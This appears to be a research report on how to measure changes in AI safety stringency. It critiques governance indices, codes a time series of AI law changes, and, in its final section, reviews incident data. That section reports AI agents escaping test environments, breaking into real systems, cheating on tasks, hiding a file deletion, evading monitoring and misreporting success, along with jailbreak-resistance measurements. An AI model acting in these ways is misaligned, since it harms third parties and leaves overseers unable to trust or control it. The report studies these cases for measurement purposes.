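The United States has passed more AI laws than any other G20 country, but it scores well below France and Italy on the Global Index, where EU members hold eight of the top ten places.

Counting laws favors a country that passes many narrow laws over one that passes a few broad ones. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, and one of its 25 laws is the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent. The EU put its main rules for 27 countries into a single AI Act. If Stanford HAI listed the EU separately, the act would count as one law.

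The count also leaves out most of China's AI regulation, because it covers only bills that became law and China regulates AI largely through measures issued by government agencies. Prabhakar and colleagues list binding rules on synthetic media from 2022, on generative AI from 2023 and on labeling from 2025, some of which require security assessments. China's low score on the Global Index probably has other causes, because that index also gives credit for worker protections, public disclosure of the government's own algorithms and an active civil society.

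Other indices rank countries differently. A July 2026 index of 40 countries put the United States first and China second, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US*. One of its four dimensions concerns capability, which would favor these two countries regardless of how they regulate AI, because they build most of the leading models. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranks Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom highest. Yet Japan's AI law has no fines for companies, and the United Kingdom has no general AI law.

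Some measures show little difference between countries. The World Internet Conference gives at least a B for laws and policies to any country with one binding AI rule of a listed kind, and it accepts state laws and EU regulations. California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act and China's generative AI measures would each be enough, so the United States, the EU's members and China all get at least a B, although their requirements for frontier developers differ a great deal.

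### Where the scores go wrong

A count gives every law the same weight. A law that creates a commission to study AI adds one to the total, as would a law that forbids releasing a dangerous model without a license. The count also includes laws that limit regulation. Montana's Right to Compute Act, one of the state AI laws that Stanford HAI highlights, restricts the government's power to regulate the use of computers and AI tools, but it counts as much as SB 53.

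Removing a rule can also raise a count of regulations. Stanford HAI found 58 AI-related federal regulations in the United States in 2025, compared with one in 2016. The 2025 examples include the executive order that replaced the previous administration's order on safe AI and directed agencies to drop actions taken under it. Using this series to measure strictness would count the withdrawal of a safety policy as an increase in strictness.

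Most indices give severe risks only a small part of the score. In the method of Prabhakar and colleagues, safety is one of five equally weighted categories, alongside others such as individual rights and economic benefits. Legal force has even less influence. It is one of at least four parts of one criterion, enforceability, which is itself one of six criteria in its category. Its share of the total is therefore at most

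1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 0.83%

If a government replaced a binding AI law, which scores 5 for legal force, with detailed voluntary guidance, which scores 2, that three-point drop alone would lower the country's total by no more than 0.025 on a five-point scale. Penalties would presumably disappear too, but even if the whole enforceability criterion fell by three points, the total would fall by only 0.1. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to look at the category and criterion scores before the total, and readers who did so would see the change.

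Whether an index counts state or provincial law matters more for the United States than for most countries. US state legislatures passed 150 laws that mention AI in 2025, compared with 11 national laws across the whole G20, though Stanford HAI used different search methods for the two counts. Prabhakar and colleagues leave out state law unless an evaluator chooses otherwise. Their default would omit California's SB 53, even though several of the largest frontier developers have their headquarters in that state. If state law is included, however, a rule that applies in one small state could count as if it covered the country. Giving one score for federal law and another for the rules that bind each developer would avoid both errors.

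Few indices measure enforcement well. The Global Center on AI Governance found evidence of implementation for only 55% of the policies in force, but it accepts budgets, consultations and new programs as evidence, none of which requires a regulator to act against a company. The World Internet Conference does look for penalties and investigations, but its rules can give a country with narrower laws a higher grade. A country with one law on deepfakes and one investigation of an AI product would get an A for laws and policies, while a country with binding duties for every frontier developer would get a B if its regulator had not yet opened a case.

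Its grades also mix the actions of governments and companies. A country can earn an A for testing if its institutions have published results from attacks on particular models and from tests of complete systems, and company system cards count as evidence. The United States could therefore keep a high grade for testing even if it repealed every rule requiring tests, as long as companies such as OpenAI kept publishing their results.

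Researchers may fail to find a rule that exists, and indices handle this differently. The World Internet Conference records a "no" when its researchers find no evidence in the listed sources. Prabhakar and colleagues mark an item as not scorable if they cannot tell from their search whether a provision exists. If three parts of a criterion score 4 and the evaluator cannot find the documents for the fourth, their method gives an average of 4. Treating the fourth as absent would give 3.25. A government that stopped publishing its rules online could therefore lose points if missing evidence were scored as absence, even if the rules had not changed.

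Automated scoring adds another source of error. Ria warns that nobody has audited the map's scores and that Claude can misread or miss policies, especially in other languages. A newer version of Claude may also apply the same written definitions more strictly or find documents that the older version missed. Either change could shift many countries' scores in the same month. Ria could estimate this effect by having both versions score the same saved documents.

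Averages across countries can mislead for the same reasons as the Foundation Model Transparency Index's averages across companies. The *AGILE Index 2025* (2025), which also compares national AI governance, expanded from 14 countries to 40 and revised its method, so its average can't be compared with the previous edition's.

### What an index of safety stringency would need

A better index would score individual obligations instead of whole laws or countries. The closest so far is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). It records each provision, or the lack of one, on assessing severe risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. It covers the EU but not the United States or China, because it is limited to jurisdictions without a frontier developer.

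Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, so they would score fairly similarly on an index that counted subjects. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and only the EU had a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. An index of safety stringency would have to account for these differences in legal force.

An index would need to score each obligation on frontier developers on at least four things: how many of the relevant developers and models it covers, whether it is binding, how large the penalties are, and whether the regulator has the staff, expertise and legal powers to enforce it. The table shows invented scores from 0 to 1 for one obligation, testing for severe risks before release.

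| Situation | Coverage | Legal force | Penalties | Enforcement capacity | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Binding law | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Same law, regulator loses 80% of its staff | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The average falls by only 13% when the regulator loses most of its staff, because a strong text makes up for weak enforcement. The product of the four scores falls by 80%, which is probably closer to the truth, since a fine matters little if nobody can detect a violation. But the product is also zero for the voluntary code, although some companies would follow it. Publishing all four scores would let readers see what changed and try both methods.

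The index should also record when each obligation takes effect. Colorado passed a law on AI discrimination in 2024 and later postponed its main compliance dates to mid-2026. Counting laws by the year they passed would place it in 2024 and leave out the delay. An index of rules in force would score the law only once its duties applied, and a separate column for planned dates would show the postponement.

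The top score should correspond to a fixed requirement, such as a binding duty to pass independent tests before release. If it instead went to whichever law was strictest at the time, the leading jurisdictions could all weaken their rules together and keep their top scores. The requirement should also be stricter than any current law, so that countries have room to score higher. The OECD's environmental index left many countries little room to do so on emissions limits.

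Whenever the method changes, the publisher should rescore earlier years. It can do so only if it has saved the laws, guidance and enforcement records as they stood each year.

Even if each country's score were good, an average over all countries would be a poor summary. Of the 306 new cases of policy coverage in the second Global Index, 203 were in the Global South, but the most capable models come mostly from the United States and China. Worldwide coverage could therefore keep growing while the rules for most frontier developers weakened. Weighting each jurisdiction by the number of frontier models its rules cover would make the index reflect the risk better.

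Those weights would need regular updates, because a law's coverage can change while its text stays the same. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As companies train larger models, the law will cover more of the industry. If developers instead learn to reach the same abilities with less computing power, the law will protect less because some dangerous models will fall below the threshold.

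## Turning government policy reversals into a time series

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked an executive order on AI safety that President Biden had signed less than fifteen months earlier. An index that scores each country once a year would show this only as a change in the country's total score, if at all. To track when governments tightened or loosened their rules, researchers can instead record each change separately and build a time series from those records.

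### One change to one obligation

The best unit is one change to one obligation, because a single law can change several duties in different directions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for two groups of high-risk AI systems and gave some companies more time to start marking AI-generated content. It also replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning. But it added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A researcher who coded the law as one event would have to give it one direction, while coding it by obligation records four loosenings and one tightening.

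Here is the record for one of those changes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Obligation | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants |
| Date announced | November 2025 (proposal); July 8, 2026 (signed) |
| Date in force | July 27, 2026; the duties themselves now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026 |
| Jurisdiction | European Union |
| Who is bound | Companies and public bodies that supply or use these systems |
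| Direction | Looser (a 16-month delay) |
| Legal force | Binding, with fines |
| Stated reason | Technical standards and national authorities were not ready |

Coders must judge whether an amendment tightened or loosened a rule by comparing it with existing law, not with an earlier draft. The EU's member governments announced that the amendment "reduces the grace period" for marking AI content from six months to three, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the EU diplomatic service's copy of the announcement. They were apparently comparing it with the original proposal. The AI Act had no such grace period, so the amendment loosened the duty. The amending regulation also gives companies four months, not three. Coders who relied on the announcement would have got both the direction and the length wrong, so they need to check every entry against the official text.

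Existing trackers can help researchers find events. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, already splits laws into obligations and records stages such as "adopted" and "in grace period". But counts based on its titles would be unreliable. For example, the entry *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including testing requirements* covers a law that "entered into force" in July 2026, but that law postponed the testing requirements.

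AGORA, an archive run by a research center at Georgetown University, covers most US federal AI laws enacted or proposed since 2020. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) notes that it typically leaves out general laws that also affect AI. Leaving out such laws can distort the record. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages. Four months earlier, the EU had extended its general product liability rules to software, including AI. A time series limited to AI laws would include the withdrawal but not the extension.

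### Flow and stock

The same records can produce two series. The flow counts changes by the date on which a government made them final. The stock counts the binding obligations in force on a given day:

Stock now = earlier stock + obligations that have started − obligations that have ended

The flow and the stock often change at different times. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, but it bound developers only from January 2026, so the flow rose in 2025 and the stock in 2026. The EU's delay counts as a loosening in the flow but left the stock unchanged, because it took effect six days before the first of the postponed duties was due to start.

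### Thirty changes in three years

The table codes thirty changes in the United States, the EU and South Korea. It covers only the main duties in each measure and leaves out pledges by companies. "Frontier" means that a duty applies specifically to developers of the most capable models. Where a measure was signed or officially promulgated, the table uses that date.

| Date | Measure | Changes counted | Duties start |
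|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | +1 frontier: report training and safety tests to the government | January 2024 |
| June 13, 2024 | EU AI Act | +1 frontier: assess and reduce severe risks; +5 other: banned uses, staff knowledge, marking AI content, two groups of high-risk systems | February 2025 to August 2027 |
| September 29, 2024 | Veto of California's SB 1047 | None | – |
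| January 20, 2025 | Repeal of Order 14110 | −1 frontier | – |
| January 21, 2025 | South Korea's AI Basic Act | +1 frontier: manage risks from the largest models; +2 other: labeling, high-impact uses | January 2026 |
| February 2025 | EU plan to withdraw the AI Liability Directive | None | – |
| September 29, 2025 | California's SB 53 | +3 frontier: publish and follow a framework, report on new models, report serious incidents | January 2026 |
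| December 11, 2025 | US order against state AI laws | None | – |
| December 19, 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | +3 frontier: safety protocol, incident reports, ban on releasing models that pose critical risks | January 2027 |
| March 27, 2026 | RAISE Act amendments | −1 frontier: ban on dangerous releases removed | – |
| Early June 2026 | US order on government review | +1 frontier, voluntary: early access for up to 30 days | – |
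| June 12 and 30, 2026 | US suspension of two Anthropic models, then its end | +1 and −1 frontier | Immediately |
| July 6, 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | +4 frontier: similar to SB 53, plus yearly independent audits | January 2027 and January 2028 |
| July 8, 2026 | EU amendments to the AI Act | +1 other, −4 other | July 2026 to August 2028 |

New York's entries show why coding only a law's first signed text may not be enough. The version signed in December 2025 prohibited releases that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Three months later, before enforcement had begun, the state replaced that whole article and dropped the ban, as New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. The new version follows California's law more closely, and Governor Kathy Hochul's stated reason was that the original imposed broad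 duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also capped penalties and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A full coding would record those changes for each remaining duty.

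### The result under three rules

The next table adds up the changes for each half-year under three weighting rules. The first rule gives every change the same weight. The second gives a binding duty a weight of 1 and a voluntary one 0.2. The third weights changes equally but counts only frontier duties. The last two columns show the stock of binding duties at the end of each period.

| Period | Flow, equal weights | Flow, by legal force | Flow, frontier only | Stock, all | Stock, frontier |
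|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2023 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| January–June 2024 | +6 | +6 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| July–December 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| January–June 2025 | +2 | +2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| July–December 2025 | +6 | +6 | +6 | 3 | 1 |
| January–June 2026 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| July–December 1, 2026 | +1 | +1 | +4 | 10 | 5 |

With equal weights, no half-year shows more loosening than tightening. With weights based on legal force, the first half of 2026 shows net loosening, because New York removed a binding ban while the federal government added only a request. Counting only frontier duties makes the second half of 2026 look much stricter, because that count excludes the EU's delays. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the EU amendment did not postpone the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

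Trump's repeal cut the frontier stock from one duty to zero, where it stayed until the EU's duties on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. Article 101, which allows fines for developers of these models, did not take effect on that date, according to the text of the AI Act in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*. A coder who counted only duties backed by a working penalty would keep the stock at zero until California's law took effect in January 2026.

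The repeal barely shows in the flow because South Korea promulgated its law the next day. The National Assembly had passed that law on December 26, 2024, and if the series used that date, the first half of 2025 would show −1 under all three rules. Whether the series shows a reversal by the government with the most frontier developers can therefore depend on which date it uses for another country's law.

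Looking at each government separately is more informative. The US federal government replaced one binding duty with one voluntary request, so its direction changed in January 2025. The EU added six duties, then later loosened four and tightened one. Its direction changed in July 2026, or in November 2025 if the series uses the date of the proposal. US states added ten frontier duties and removed one.

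The state total exaggerates how much more developers have to do, because a company can probably satisfy California and Illinois with the same framework and the same report on a new model. If each kind of duty is counted only once, the ten additions fall to five: California's three duties, New York's short-lived ban and Illinois's audits. The total still leaves out shorter deadlines, such as Illinois's requirement to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

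The series also depends on which countries it covers. China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Including them would keep the frontier stock above zero throughout, although they apply to services offered to the public in China.

### Legal duties when a company revises its framework

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's list of definitions doesn't cover what counts as material. Illinois has a similar rule, which starts in 2028 under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

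The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree to give each revised framework a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why it changed. They must send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. They have to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks.

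California therefore requires companies to publish a reason for each material change, but not a list of the changes. In the EU, the regulator receives that list, but the public may see only a summary. A company covered by both sets of rules could meet all these requirements and still weaken its framework.

A time series based only on laws can miss a weakened standard. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but it sets no minimum for when they must stop a release. If a company changes "we will pause" to "we may pause", its legal duty weakens when the new version takes effect, even though the law itself has not changed. Researchers can catch this only if they link the record of each law to the company frameworks it makes enforceable.

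### A bill that never bound anyone

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The veto removed no existing duty, so it scores zero in both the flow and the stock.

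Some researchers may want to count Newsom's veto of SB 1047 as a loosening, because it prevented a stricter standard. They would then also have to count the legislature's approval of the bill a month earlier as a tightening, and the two would cancel out. Both fit better in a separate series for proposals, which would also show how ambitions changed. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which Newsom signed one year after the veto. An earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. California dropped that requirement, and Illinois later adopted one that starts two years sooner.

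The record should include the reason a politician gives for a decision, but later decisions can cast doubt on that reason. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53 also has a computing-power threshold, and most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the size threshold can't have been his whole objection. SB 53 does answer part of it, since a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year, and its duties are lighter than those in SB 1047.

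### Orders that threaten other laws

In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order bound agencies, not developers, and repealed no state law, so its immediate score is zero. If a court or Congress later strikes down a state duty because of this policy, that decision is the event to count.

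A threat may still have an effect before then if a state writes a weaker law to avoid a fight. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after the order, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) pointed out, and by then had already agreed to change it. The timing is consistent with federal pressure, but also with industry lobbying and with Hochul's own explanation that the bill was too vague. Coders can record the order and its date as a threat, but they have no basis for counting New York's amendments as a result of it.

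### The size of a delay

Scoring a reversal as −1 gives a delay the same weight as a repeal, and a four-month delay the same weight as a sixteen-month one. Multiplying the number of duties by the months lost gives a better idea of the size of a delay. The EU's amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months and those for systems built into products by 12, or 28 duty-months in total. The extra time for marking AI content adds four, but only for systems already on the market by August 2, 2026.

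The lawmakers wrote that companies lacked the standards they needed to comply and that several of the bodies meant to supervise them did not exist yet. They also said the changes did not reduce the level of protection the AI Act seeks. A coder records this explanation without deciding whether it is right. The direction field covers only whether companies had to meet the requirement as early as before, and they did not.

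### A firm pledge and a softer law

In 2023, companies pledged to the White House that they would do internal and external testing before release. SB 53 requires a large developer only to state how far outside evaluators were involved, so one that used none can comply by saying so. If companies come to treat the law as a replacement for the pledge, they will be held to a weaker standard, though California can enforce it and nobody could enforce the pledge.

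Suppose a coder gives the pledge 3 points for content and the law 1 point, then multiplies each score by a weight for legal force, which is 1 for the law. If voluntary promises have a weight of 0.2, the pledge scores 0.6 and the exchange counts as a tightening. If they have a weight of 0.4, the pledge scores 1.2 and the exchange counts as a loosening. The result flips at one-third, and there is no established weight for a voluntary promise. The right weight depends on how often companies keep such promises, which varies between them. Recording content and legal force in separate columns avoids this false precision, and the pledge stays in the record until a company withdraws it.

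### The suspension of June 2026

In early June 2026, the White House asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Tech Times reported in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) that the review was voluntary and gave officials no authority to block a launch.

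On June 12, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

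Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government later let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos, and that Anthropic announced on June 30 that officials had relaxed the controls. Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities early access to future models.

The suspension fits better in a separate series of enforcement actions than in the half-year totals above, where its start and end cancel out. That series would record its duration, the company affected and the evidence officials gave. Counting the suspension as a new safety rule would be wrong, because it applied to one company for 18 days and set no published test that another developer could follow. Coding only standing rules would miss it and make US policy that month look purely voluntary. The promise of early access belongs with the voluntary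 measures.

The stated reason is especially weak evidence here. The administration cited the risk that hostile users would bypass the safeguards, but it had been in open conflict with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models since earlier in the year. The public record doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

### Agreement between coders

Since many of these entries need judgment, at least two people have to code them independently. The share of entries on which they agree is a poor measure, because most changes in the set are tightenings and coders would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

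Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose each coder labels 23 of the 30 changes as tighter and 7 as looser, and they agree on 26. That is 87% agreement, but chance alone would produce about 64%. Kappa is therefore only 0.63.

Agreement on legal material tends to fall in this range. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), trained legal experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely AI systems were to comply with articles of the AI Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on a similar measure, which *AIReg-Bench* describes as too low for strong conclusions. For one credit-scoring system, the three experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5.

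Clear instructions help coders agree. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), three people labeled 75 items under European and American rules, then relabeled 35 disputed ones with the legal conditions written out beside each item. Pairwise kappa on those items was 0.73 to 0.91. *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) found that agreement among coders of court opinions rose after the team introduced a chart that broke each decision into simpler questions.

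Coders could use a chart to score each policy change. They would first check whether the decision was final and whether it bound any developer. They would then check what the law required the day before, and whether the change affected the content of the duty, its coverage, its penalty or only its date. Two coders who follow the chart should both give the SB 1047 veto a zero and the EU's delay a minus. They may still disagree about whether those scores are right, but they will be arguing about a published rule rather than what each coder had in mind.

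A study should also report coder agreement separately for each field. Coders will rarely differ on the jurisdiction, so a high average across all fields could hide poor agreement on direction, which determines what the series shows.

### Starting in 2022 or in late 2023

The starting date makes little difference to the net total for the full set of thirty changes. A series that begins in 2022 totals +16, and one that begins on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed his order, totals +15.

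The start date changes the conclusion for a series that covers only the US federal government. A series starting in 2022 includes both Biden's order and its repeal, so the net change in binding duties is zero. A series starting in November 2023 includes only the repeal, so it shows a net loss of one. The start date also matters for a series of proposals that includes the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022. Starting in 2022 captures both the proposal and its withdrawal, while starting in late 2023 captures only the withdrawal.

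The cause is the same in both cases. Anything that already exists when a series begins can only appear in it as a loss, unless the researcher records it in the opening stock. Listing every duty, pledge and live proposal on the first day would solve most of this problem. A series starting in November 2023 would then include the White House pledges of that July, so a company's later retreat from them would appear as a loss from a known level.

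Each start date also suits a different question. A series that starts in 2022 will almost certainly show a rise, as it would for company promises. Starting in late 2023 shows whether governments kept the requirements they had begun to set once they took the risk seriously, which is closer to what critics mean when they say that standards are falling.

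## Incidents, safety tests and other outcome measures

Rules, staff and testing time are supposed to prevent harm, so if safety standards have fallen, outcomes should eventually get worse. Researchers have data on how often AI causes harm, how hard it is to break models' safeguards, and how often models misbehave in tests, but these measures do not all show the same trend.

### Counts of incidents

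The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Human editors review each submission. Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022.

The database has grown faster since then. The table uses its incident numbers from a series of quarterly roundups that includes Atherton (2025), *AI Incident Roundup*. The last row instead uses the newest number on the AI Incident Database's home page.

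| Period when added | Incident numbers | New incidents | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 | 60 |

The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in news from many countries, so its numbers are much higher. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. By late September, the OECD had recorded about 17,991 incidents and hazards.

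Some of this growth comes from how the editors search for incidents. Atherton (2026) noticed AI-made videos around an election in Kosovo, then searched the local press for earlier cases. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July concern Kosovo. The 148 also include a wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

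The counts also provide little information about the severe risks that safety frameworks cover. About half of all reported incidents involve tools that generate images, voices or video, according to MIT, and the share involving fraud and scams rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Only 11 of the 148 incidents were in the group for AI agents and cybersecurity. The total could therefore double because criminals found a new use for voice cloning, even if every frontier developer had become more careful.

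### The break-ins of 2026

The incidents most relevant to frontier developers' standards are those in which their own models entered outside systems without permission. In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a controlled test environment and were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misaligned behavior and described six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). By mid-October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The last four involved financial, medical and government data, and OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

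Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In a similar incident in late October, agents run by the testing company Trajectory Labs tried to attack the website of the research group Epoch AI.

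These cases show that developers' controls failed, but not whether failures became more common. Much of the rise in disclosures came from searching old records, and a company that never searched its logs would have had much less to disclose. *OpenAI's cleanup signals a shift to outside oversight* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's review covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios report quoted by Parekh (2026).

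Most of OpenAI's cases happened in May and June, but most were disclosed in the autumn, so when the cases appear in a series also depends on which date it uses. To find out whether 2026 was worse than 2025, the companies could run the same search on a random sample of logs from each year.

### From counts to rates

A count of recorded incidents combines three things:

Recorded incidents = amount of use × real incidents per unit of use × share that someone detects and reports

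Incident counts, safety test results and other outcome measures can each change without any change in how cautious developers are. More people use AI each year, and more capable models can cause kinds of harm that earlier ones could not. Better monitoring and new reporting laws also raise the share of incidents that become public.

In the following invented example, recorded incidents double while use quadruples.

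| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 million | 200 million |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Incidents per million users | 2 | 1 |
| Total harm, at $10,000 per incident | $1 million | $2 million |

The rate of harm per user has halved, so each person is safer, but total harm has doubled. Both figures are accurate, so a company could cite the rate while its critics cite the total.

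Better detection could reverse the second conclusion. If people reported one incident in ten in the earlier year and one in five in the later year, each year had 1,000 incidents. In that case, the real rate fell by three-quarters and total harm did not rise.

More severe incidents would have the opposite effect. If detection stayed the same but the average incident in the later year cost $50,000, recorded harm would rise tenfold. Harm per user would rise from 2 cents to 5 cents, even though incidents per user had halved. Severity varies widely in practice. *Reward Hacking in the Wild*, a collection of 3,607 unverified user complaints about AI agents, rates 41% of them as negligible and 3.4% as severe, according to its project page.

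There are few good figures for how much AI is used. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices. A better approach is to sample real use and count the failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting success. Repeating the study each year with the same definitions would show whether these rates were changing, if the mix of tasks stayed similar.

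### How long safeguards hold

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its developer has trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many such requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find one.

AISI's best-known comparison involves two leading AI systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Experts broke the first system's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. Breaking the second system's protections took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. However, AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

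This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but weaker evidence that they did so across the industry. AISI did not name the two systems, which may come from different companies. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reported that the latest models from different companies could take anywhere from 30 minutes to five hours to break. Part of the 40-fold gap could therefore come from differences between companies instead of a change over time.

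The improvement was also narrow. Davies described one model whose safeguards took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Models that anyone can download are much harder to protect because users can remove the safeguards.

Davies called expert time a "pretty rough" metric. Testers also improve, so a constant breaking time may mean the safeguards got stronger. If AISI's experts have become twice as fast, a system that takes them seven hours to break now would have taken 14 before. But once someone publishes a working attack, a novice may be able to use it in minutes. The series also depends on AISI's access to models, which it temporarily lost for some new ones in September 2026.

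The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives newer figures for a different measure, the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For biological weapons, that chance is 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once within 24 attempts on Astra and 11 on Neon. The real number of attempts needed could be higher if the developer notices and bans the attacker.

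Gray Swan also runs public competitions to break models. In spring 2025, participants succeeded 62,000 times in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, according to Gray Swan (2025). In November 2026, participants succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts. The models, targets and attackers had all changed, so the small drop may not mean that models had become harder to break. The differences between models were much larger than this drop, with success rates in November ranging from 0.3% to 11.4%.

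### Rates of misbehavior in tests

The tracker also measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating. It tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, running each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

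The table combines results from the tracker with those in InternetUA's report.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

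These results do not yet show a trend. Google's rate appears to have fallen from 62.8% to 8.0% between generations, but the comparison is between different types of model, since Flash is Google's line of smaller, faster models. Gray Swan could measure a trend by testing successive models of the same type.

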